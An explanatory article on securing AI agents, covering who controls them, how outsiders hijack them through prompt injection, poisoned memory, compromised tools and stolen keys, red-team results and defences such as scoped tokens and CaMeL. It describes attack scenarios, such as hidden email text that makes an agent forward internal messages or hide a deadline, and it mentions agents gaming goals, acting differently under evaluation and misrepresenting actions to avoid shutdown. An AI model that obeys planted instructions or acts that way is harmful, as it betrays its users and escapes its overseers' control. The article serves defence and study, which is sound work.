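# Security of AI agents: supervision, misuse, sabotage and conflict

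## What is an AI agent, and what does securing one involve?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's payment system. People use agents to write code, answer customers, sort mail and buy things, and most of these jobs require access that a careful person would not give to a stranger. Securing an agent means keeping its actions within what the people entitled to direct it have asked for, and preventing those people from using it to wrong others.

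### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent is given a goal, such as "return these shoes", and carries out the steps. It looks for the receipt, fills in the shop's form and books a pickup. A chatbot asked how to return shoes explains these steps, but the person still has to do them. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), the report of a Georgetown University workshop, describes an agent for this errand that Google previewed in May 2024.

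It does them in a cycle. The model first reads its context, which is text containing the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. It then plans, and may decide to search the mailbox for the order. A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, naming the search tool and the words to look for. A layer of ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, runs the search and adds the result to the context. The model reads the order number there and begins the next round. If the shop's form rejects the order because the return period has ended, the model can change the plan and write to customer service. The cycle stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request, or when the scaffolding reaches a preset limit.

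Besides the model and the tools, an agent has instructions, memory and credentials. The instructions include the user's request and any standing rules the organisation has written. Memory is the stored text that carries over from one round, or one day, to the next. Some products now rely on it heavily. For example, OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that the company announced in September 2026, retain context and keep working over time, according to Shipper (2026) in *Vibe Check*. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. They matter most for security because they limit the damage an agent can do. Without credentials for a bank account, for example, a model can give bad advice about the account but can't empty it.

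The cycle is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, because the owner's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same context. But every action passes through the scaffolding, where ordinary code can block it regardless of what the model has written.

No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. Toner and colleagues prefer to ask how agentic a system is, based on four properties: how complex its goals are, how open-ended its environment is, how far it makes and revises its own plans, and whether it acts directly or leaves the acting to a person. In their hacking example, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human intruder scores low on direct action, while a system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion from one instruction scores high on all four properties.

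For some time, unreliability limited the use of agents. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent cannot repair its mistakes, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a fifty-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. When the Georgetown workshop asked an agent in 2024 to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch, it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Few people would have trusted that agent with a payment system, so it had little opportunity to do harm. Agents have since improved enough that people trust them with much more.

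### How widely people use agents, and for how long at a stretch

Plain chat still has far more users than agents do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than 35 million for its work products, ChatGPT Work and the agent Codex, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). Large organisations are ahead of smaller ones in scaling agents. In a McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their employer was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The answers are employees' impressions of their own employers, from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Benaich cautions in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that the survey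 does not count firms or prove that any firm uses AI throughout.

How long agents work unattended is harder to measure, partly because the most quoted figures are for how long a person would take to do the same task. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. The agent may need much less time, for which OpenAI offers only a loose range, "minutes or hours". By June, the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's internal users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running many agents at once.

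Data from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggest that a typical stretch is short. For its coding agent, Claude Code, the median was about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of stretches passed 45 minutes in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That figure is nearly a year old, and the field changes quickly. More recently, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Yet agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (2026). An AI company's staff are not typical users, but the two findings together suggest that agents get through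 a lot of work and often stop to ask, so people could speed them up considerably just by letting them ask less.

### Who controls what

Suppose a firm gives its employees an assistant that runs on a commercial model. Four parties have a stake in what the assistant does.

The provider is the company that develops the model or agent and makes it available. It uses training to shape how the model tends to behave and what the model refuses to do. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also look for abuse and close accounts.

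The deployer, here the employer, is the organisation that sets up an agent for its own purposes and decides what the agent can access. The deployer has most of the practical power over the agent because it writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and issues the credentials. It also decides which actions need a human's approval and who may read the records.

The user gives the agent its tasks. An employee, for example, can phrase a request carefully, watch the work and perhaps stop it, but may not know how the employer configured the assistant or have any say in it.

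Third parties are everyone else the agent's work involves, such as the shop that receives the shoes, the sender of an email, or the colleague whose calendar the assistant checks. They cannot control the agent's settings, but they write much of what it reads, and an honest third party cannot know what the agent will do with that text.

One party can hold several of these roles. A programmer who installs a coding agent on a personal laptop is both its deployer and its user, and Anthropic is both provider and deployer to its own staff. Separating the roles still helps when something goes wrong, because it shows who could have prevented it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023, was an early attempt to assign duties on this basis. It gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake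 and ends up with an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The provider could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate them, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, the paper proposed agreeing beforehand on what a prudent party in each role should do.

### Four security problems

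The plane ticket was a blunder. Security is mostly concerned with worse, and with agents the trouble can start in four different places.

An outsider can hijack someone else's agent and make it act for them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with suppliers, and for convenience gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, because the records show a trusted agent doing its usual work.

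A user or deployer can misuse the agent by deliberately using it to harm or wrong others. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company has an agent that installs software patches and can write to any file on its devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. The insider has no authority to delete those logs, but doesn't need to break into anything because the agent has that authority and accepts the request.

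An agent can also cause problems when nobody means harm, by exceeding its instructions unprompted. For example, an agent told to maximize a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the system meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. The agencies list other causes, such as ambiguous instructions and long chains of tool use that nobody foresaw.

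Finally, the deployer can use the agent against its own users. This is strictly a kind of misuse, but it deserves separate treatment because the victims rely on the agent and cannot inspect its settings. In a hypothetical case, an employer gives every employee an assistant to manage email, then adds a standing instruction to report to management anyone who seems to be looking for another job or talking to a union. This is called agentic surveillance. Agents with the necessary access are already common in at least one company. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, even nontechnical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars, draw up to-do lists from their messages and brief them before meetings. Such agents are convenient for employees, who would see no difference if an employer added the reporting instruction.

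### What conventional security covers

Four terms from security methods that long predate agents recur throughout the subject. A threat model is an account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Defenders use it to decide what to protect first. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. For example, an agent returning shoes needs to search one mailbox and use one shop's website, but it should not be able to delete mail. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside, so that developers can test an agent without its failures causing harm. An audit log is a record of what each account or program did and when. Investigators rely on it after an incident, so the agent should not be able to alter it.

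The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents with these established methods because an agent, like any other IT system, has software, a network and accounts. This is sensible, but the methods developed largely to check whether whoever is asking has permission. They therefore suit hijacking much better than the other threats, since a hijacker is an outsider without authority. Defenders can try to keep the hijacker away from the agent, and can limit what the agent may do in case that fails. Even against hijacking the methods are an imperfect fit, as the purchasing agent's innocent-looking records show.

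People who misuse an agent often have permission to use it. Access controls check who someone is and what they may access, but not what they intend. Companies have long dealt with dishonest insiders, and some of what they learned applies to agents. One example is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. A patching agent without write access to the firewall logs could not have erased them. Least privilege does less to stop a user who applies an agent's legitimate abilities to a harmful purpose, such as someone who is allowed to send email and uses it for fraud.

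An agent that exceeds its instructions poses a different difficulty, since there is no adversary to put in the threat model. Tight permissions and a sandbox still limit the damage, but they cannot remove the problem, because the server agent may need authority over updates to do its job. Testing beforehand is also of limited help. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, and may even bypass system-level instructions to reach an objective. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the use of assistants that read everybody's mail.

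Conventional security offers almost no protection against a deployer that turns an agent against its users, because the deployer draws up the threat model, grants the access and keeps the logs. An employer's security team that examined the assistant in the example above would find a properly authorised system doing what its owner had configured it to do. Any check on that employer has to come from someone the employer does not control, such as the provider or a court.

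## How can an outsider turn an organisation's agent against it?

The simplest way to hijack an agent is to send it a message. A thief who wants a company's files would normally have to steal a password or fool an employee. If the company has an agent that reads incoming mail and has access to those files, a well-worded email may be enough, because the agent may mistake the email's text for an order. This is prompt injection, the best-studied form of hijacking. An outsider can also attack an agent through its memory, tools, credentials or training data, or through other agents it trusts.

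### Why models mistake data for instructions

Older software had a similar problem, and programmers largely know how to prevent it. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database command by inserting a visitor's text into a template. A visitor who types database code instead of a name can then change the command, for example to make it list every customer. Programmers can prevent this by sending the database the command with a blank where the name goes, and sending the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

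Language models have no separate place for data, because they take in instructions and emails alike as one sequence of text. Providers insert markers that show where a tool's output begins and ends, and they train models not to follow instructions found there. This training makes models less likely to follow such instructions, but nothing in their design prevents it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats agent hijacking as the latest case of an old failure to separate instructions from data.

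Forbidding the assistant to follow instructions in emails wouldn't work. Someone who tells it to "deal with the list Maria sent" wants it to do what Maria's email asks. The assistant has to judge which requests the user would endorse, and an attacker can write a request that looks like one of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), which reports how the company tested the model, describes a typical case. An email contains hidden text telling the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and may forward the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't need to pick a victim.

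The user may never find out about an attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that people tend to look only at an agent's final reply, because the record of its tool use is long and tedious. In one of their test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

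### Other ways in

Memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. An agent might read a false statement that a supplier has changed its bank details and save it as a note. Weeks later, when the original message is no longer in its context, the agent may pay the wrong account. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, that such dormant threats can get past filters that check only the current exchange.

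An attacker can exploit an agent's tools in two ways. The first is to give a malicious tool a persuasive description. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies note that agents choose persuasively described tools more often. The second is to alter a tool that was safe when the organisation installed it. Tools send text back to the model, so the altered tool can send it the attacker's instructions. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a customer-support agent gives an outside scheduling component broad access at start-up and never checks again. An attacker who takes over the component can reach functions for managing customer accounts, then move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

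An attacker who steals an agent's key can act as the agent without involving the model, so the model's training to refuse harmful requests offers no protection. Organisations make this easier when they leave keys unchanged or share one key among several agents. The theft is also hard to detect, because monitoring software compares activity with what has been normal for an identity, and the thief is using a familiar one.

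Before an organisation deploys an agent, an attacker can bias the model's later decisions by getting corrupted material into its training data. The attack is hard to aim, but defenders would also find it hard to trace, because its effect lies in the model's parameters rather than in a readable message.

Finally, agents often trust one another's output without checking it, so an attacker can hijack a less protected agent and have it pass malicious instructions to a better protected one. Zhang and colleagues describe harmful instructions spreading through groups of agents like an infection. It is unclear how readily this would happen outside a laboratory. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that had published code or other materials. Most of the evidence in those 22 concerned attacks on a single agent's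 prompts, memory or tools. Groups of agents and long-running attacks got less attention, though the reviewers caution that this describes their selection and not all research.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

An attacker can gain a lot by compromising even a minor tool. In an example from the six agencies' guidance, an attacker uses one to take over a procurement agent with broad permissions, which the organisation reviewed only once, when it first deployed the agent. Suppose the tool converts currencies. It cannot pay anyone, but its output goes into the agent's context, and the attacker now controls that output.

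The attacker makes a payment look like part of the procurement agent's job. The model generates a payment request, and the scaffolding sends it with the agent's own credentials. The payment system confirms that the sender is the procurement agent and that this agent may approve payments, so it sends the money.

Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The attacker did not break the payment system's checks, which verified that the agent had sent the request but not who had prompted the agent to send it. A longer password for the agent would therefore not have stopped the attack. The insider who had a patching agent delete the firewall logs exploited the same weakness, but could ask the agent directly.

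It also explains why the logs look legitimate. The procurement agent did approve the payment, and it had permission to do so. To uncover the fraud, an auditor would have to ask whether the organisation had any reason to make the payment, or trace the payment back to the converter's output just before it. Other agents also rely on the procurement agent's decisions. An agent that updates the accounts, for example, would treat the approval as settled and produce more records that look legitimate.

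What the attacker gains depends on the agent's authority, and hardly at all on the importance of the tool. If the agent could only have drafted payments, the attacker would have obtained only a draft, which is why the agencies emphasise limiting access so strongly.

### Hijacks of products in use

The procurement case is invented, but researchers have hijacked commercial agents in much the same way. According to infosecge's *Comment and Control*, Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, hijacked three coding agents: Google's Gemini CLI Action, GitHub's Copilot Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security flaws. All three work on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The researchers used one family of attacks on all three, putting their instructions in ordinary GitHub text, and needed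 no servers of their own.

Another case, from August 2026, involves Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the mode against prompt injection. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for the product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

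Rehberger arranged his website so that the agent's own sensible-looking steps ended with it running his code. The user had asked for a summary of a page, and the agent met an obstacle and tried to get around it, refusing to run an unfamiliar program along the way. The site contained no order to do harm. "An attack does not tell the model what to do," Rehberger wrote. A defence that works by spotting suspicious instructions can miss this kind of attack, because the attack may not contain any.

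Both cases were demonstrations, so they show that outsiders can hijack agents in real use, but not how often criminals do it. Real attacks would be hard to count if the logs look as harmless as the procurement agent's.

### What the tests have measured

The best-known early tests are CAISI's, from January 2025. They used AgentDojo, a framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent with a legitimate task comes across data containing a malicious one, and the hijack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

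The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on other office tasks that they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings. The 11% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the model resists new attacks.

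Competitions let many people look for new attacks at once. The security company Gray Swan (2025) ran one that spring in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later, smaller contest in which nearly every scenario also required the attacker to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

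The participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which real attackers usually can't do. But they had only a single turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An attacker who breaks a well-defended model may therefore be able to reuse the same attack on several others.

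Anthropic's September 2026 card includes both some of the lowest rates so far and some very high ones for the same models. The table shows results for two of these models, both using extended reasoning.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark: at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, earlier adaptive attacker: share of attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% |
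| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker: share of attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with injection probes | 12.80% | 18.21% |
| Browsing, without extra safeguards: share of attempts | 2.64% | 2.09% |
| Browsing, with auto mode | 0% | 0% |

The Gray Swan benchmark reuses 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. In the coding tests, the attacker is an AI system that Gray Swan trains on the same 40 scenarios it later attacks, with 200 attempts at each. Probes are filters that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it.

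The attack success rate against Opus 5 in coding rose from under 3% to over 90% because Gray Swan had trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, not because the model had become weaker. Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast, which is reasonable because few criminals can practise on the exact system they mean to attack.

When Anthropic's filter against misuse for hacking flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By passing requests to the older model, the filter apparently made these attacks more likely to succeed. Fable 5.1 isn't necessarily immune, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests and left it the easier ones.

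Scores also change when the test changes. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a score of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. By September the score was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. In November, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an interest in finding weaknesses, though Anthropic has the opposite interest.

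### Why a low rate is not safety

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% chance per attempt, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the chance to 0.1% helps, because the attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts for the same odds, but sending 1,000 emails takes little effort.

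This formula can work well over a short series of attempts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. From that rate, the formula predicts 0.7% after ten attempts and just over 1% after fifteen. Anthropic reports almost exactly these figures, although the rate is based on only five successes.

Treating attempts as independent tends to overstate the chance of success over longer series. VentureBeat reported that in one test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, where the agent worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, success by the 200th would be practically certain, but the actual figure was 78.6%. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each, with the average success rate rising only from 57% to 80%.

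This is because some targets are much harder than others. If an attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred, because repeating an attack helps only against agents on which it sometimes works and sometimes fails.

The formula's assumption that attempts are independent can also fail in the other direction, because an attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt. However, each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

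An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can ignore most of this. If an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, emailing it to 1,000 agents hijacks one of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all the agents run on the same model with similar instructions, the email is more likely to hijack either none of them or many at once.

The Claude Code test measured a rate of zero over 720 runs, but the true rate could be higher. If the runs were independent, the usual 95% confidence limit would allow a true rate of up to about 0.4%. If ten runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, there were effectively only 72 observations, and the limit rises to about 4%. Rehberger's result is far above both limits, but they apply only to attacks like those in the test, and his was of a different kind.

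Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. CAISI's average success rate of 57% covered tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Running the program was among the more successful attacks, and it could make many others possible. Attempts to steal a user's files succeeded less often, but that offers an organisation little reassurance, because a single theft could do serious harm.

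### Can training solve the problem?

Some security experts regard prompt injection as a permanent property of language models that organisations can only contain. In August 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted. On this view, training teaches a model to resist the attacks its makers thought of, but attackers can always phrase new ones. An agent designed to act on Maria's list can also act on a list written by a stranger. An organisation should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes obey an attacker, and limit the harm it can do when that happens.

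Others think that training and filters can bring the rate down to a tolerable level. Companies already trust employees with their accounts, even though some employees fall for fraudulent emails. Within a single model line, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell quickly, from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Models also differ greatly under the same attacker. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5, so a high rate isn't inevitable when using a language model.

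Tricking an agent is only partly like tricking an employee. A trick that fools one employee will usually not fool the whole staff at once, because employees differ from one another, whereas copies of a model share their weaknesses. An employee who has just wired money to a stranger may also feel uneasy and tell someone.

The disagreement is largely about whether resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones, and the evidence so far supports containment. The jumps from 11% to 81%, from under 3% to over 90%, and from zero to at least 60% all came from attackers who adapted to their target. Using training to lower the attack success rate may be good enough for an agent that can only summarise newsletters, but it's a poor substitute for limits on what an agent can do when that agent can approve payments. Anthropic uses other defences alongside training. Its auto mode combines probes on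 what the model reads with a separate classifier that can block the model's actions, so an attack has to get past both.

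## What technical limits can an organisation put on an agent?

An organisation that expects its agent to obey an attacker occasionally needs limits that work even when this happens. These limits have to be enforced outside the model, in the scaffolding and the systems the agent uses, because an email that manipulates the model doesn't change the rules a payment system enforces. Most of these limits are ordinary access control. A measure that stops an agent from doing harm usually also stops it from doing something useful.

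### Securing the procurement agent

The procurement agent that an attacker took over through a minor tool had almost no technical limits. Suppose its owner rebuilds it to read suppliers' emails, match invoices to orders and pay the invoices.

An agent first needs its own identity. If it logs in as an employee, which is easier to arrange, nobody can tell its payments from that employee's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies want each agent to hold its own cryptographic keys. They also want the organisation to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. These measures make it hard for one agent to pose as another. But someone has to maintain the registry, and an employee who builds a new agent has to wait for approval before using it.

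The agent also needs credentials for the payment system. A thief who steals a permanent key can use it until somebody notices, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. A stolen credential that lasts fifteen minutes gives the thief at most fifteen minutes of access. The drawback is that the agent can't pay anyone while the service that issues the credentials is down. Short-lived credentials also do little against an attacker who is steering the agent itself, because the agent keeps getting new ones as it works.

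To guard against an attacker misusing an agent's legitimate permissions, the organisation needs to check access at each action. The agencies propose replacing the single review at deployment with a central policy service that checks every request against the current rules. A rule for payments might require an approved supplier, a matching order and bank details that staff have verified. A payment invented by the attacker would then fail for lack of an order, even though the agent has a general right to pay. The rule would also block some legitimate payments. For example, if the warehouse flooded and needed pumps that night from a new supplier, the agent couldn't buy them.

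A spending cap limits the damage when a rule is wrong. If the agent can spend at most *C* per day, and the accounts staff would catch a fraud within *D* days, the loss is at most *C* × *D*. With a daily cap of $20,000 and a weekly check, that is $140,000. Checking the accounts twice as often halves the maximum loss, as halving the cap would, but without delaying large legitimate invoices.

Separating agents helps keep a compromise of one from spreading to others. The agencies suggest splitting work among agents with distinct roles, so that one reads suppliers' emails but can't make payments, and another makes payments without seeing the emails. They also suggest putting high-risk agents in their own network zones. The drawback of splitting the work is that useful information may not reach the agent that needs it. A single agent might notice a discount offered in an email and apply it to the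 payment, but separate agents can do this only if someone has included discounts in the information passed between them.

Some actions need a person's approval, especially those that are hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions these are. For moderate stakes they would accept agreement among several agents, and for high stakes they would add human approval. Agreement among agents is a weaker safeguard if they all run on the same model, because they share its weaknesses. Human approval helps only if the person really checks the action, and it makes the agent wait.

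Logs don't prevent a bad payment, but they let investigators find it. The agent should have no write access to them, and the agencies would hold any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed it. To make tampering visible, the logging system can attach to each entry a fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is a function whose output changes completely if its input changes at all. Anyone who alters one entry therefore invalidates every fingerprint after it, and an auditor who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere will notice. The log should also record what the agent read, so that an auditor can trace a payment back to the text that prompted it. The agencies concede that such logs get very long and repetitive. The logs also contain copies of a lot of private mail.

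The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, so a stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. The operator should be able to revoke the agent's credentials and end its processes. The agencies also recommend automatic triggers that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A false alarm interrupts legitimate work, perhaps after the agent has placed an order but before it has recorded it.

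Finally, the organisation needs a way to undo what the agent did. It can keep earlier versions of every contract and hold payments for some hours, though suppliers will dislike the delay. It also has to restore an earlier version of the agent's memory, because the current one may contain a false note about a supplier's bank details. Rollback can't retrieve a confidential file that the agent has already emailed to a stranger, so actions of that kind belong on the list of actions that need approval.

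### Acting for someone else

An agent acts more often for a particular employee than for the organisation as a whole, and the systems it uses need to identify that employee.

Suppose Priya, who runs the warehouse, asks the agent to order shelving. If the agent used Priya's password, it could do anything Priya can do, and the records would show only Priya. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on someone's behalf, avoids this. Priya signs in to the company's authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues a token, which is a short signed record. With suitable extensions to the standard, the token can state that the agent is acting for Priya, that only the ordering system should accept the token, and that the order has a limit such as "shelving, up to $5,000, within the next hour". The agent presents the token along with proof that it holds its own key.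 The ordering system verifies the server's signature, then checks the order against the token's terms.

An agent should be able to take an action only if the user is allowed to take it, the agent is allowed to take it and the task requires it. This rule is the usual remedy for the confused deputy problem. Under it, the patching agent could delete firewall logs for an administrator but not for the insider.

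Each time an agent passes work to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it has, and the handoff should be added to a record of who granted what to whom. The agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, and would allow delegation without approval only if it had an expiry time and such a record.

Even a perfect token, which proves that Priya authorised the agent to order shelving, can't prove that the agent chose this particular shelving because of her request rather than because of a line in a supplier's email.

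### The search for a standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up these questions in a February 2026 draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST mostly asked for advice, for example on whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to bind an agent's actions to the human who approved them. It also asked what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user allowed to see each source may not be allowed to see the result.

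Least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs, is hard to apply to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, because someone has to know what the task needs. A programmer usually knows this for ordinary software. People use agents partly because they don't want to work out the steps themselves, so they are tempted to grant broad access in case the agent needs it.

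Booth and colleagues proposed building on existing standards where possible. Besides OAuth, they listed SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, which already relies on OAuth. They limited the project to agents inside an organisation and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project could therefore help a company with its own procurement agent, but it would not yet help a shop find out whose agent is making a purchase.

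The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the outline of a November conference talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the paper. Galluzzo described the demonstration project as still planned. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from attackers. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, so they apply to agents only as one of many users of tokens. NIST staff also began a series of blog posts on agent identity in August, and the second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed in October.

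*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares several competing proposals for authorising agents, including two whose inventors independently chose the name AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other has gone to the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards group. The US government also lacks a common approach. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged that it had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). An organisation that deploys agents now can use most of the parts of an identity and authorisation system, but it has to assemble them itself and may have to rebuild the system later.

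### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Access control limits what a hijacked agent can do. Another approach is to design the agent so that untrusted text cannot determine its actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the amount of the latest shelving invoice to Omar in accounts. An ordinary agent would read the invoice email and then decide what to do next, with the email's text in its context. CaMeL divides the work between two models:

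1. The first model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, extracts the amount, looks up Omar's address in the staff directory and sends the message.
2. The second model reads the invoice and returns the amount. It has no tools, and it must give its answer in the form the program expects, here a number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may see it.
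4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy. If the policy forbids the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages, the second model may try to follow them. Because the model has no way to forward messages and the program has no step that does, the worst the model can do is return a wrong amount.

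The labels are needed because a fixed plan doesn't protect the values that go into it. If Omar's address had come from a supplier's email instead of the staff directory, an attacker could have put a different address there, and the program would have sent the message to it. With labels, the policy can block the program from sending internal information to an address that an outsider provided.

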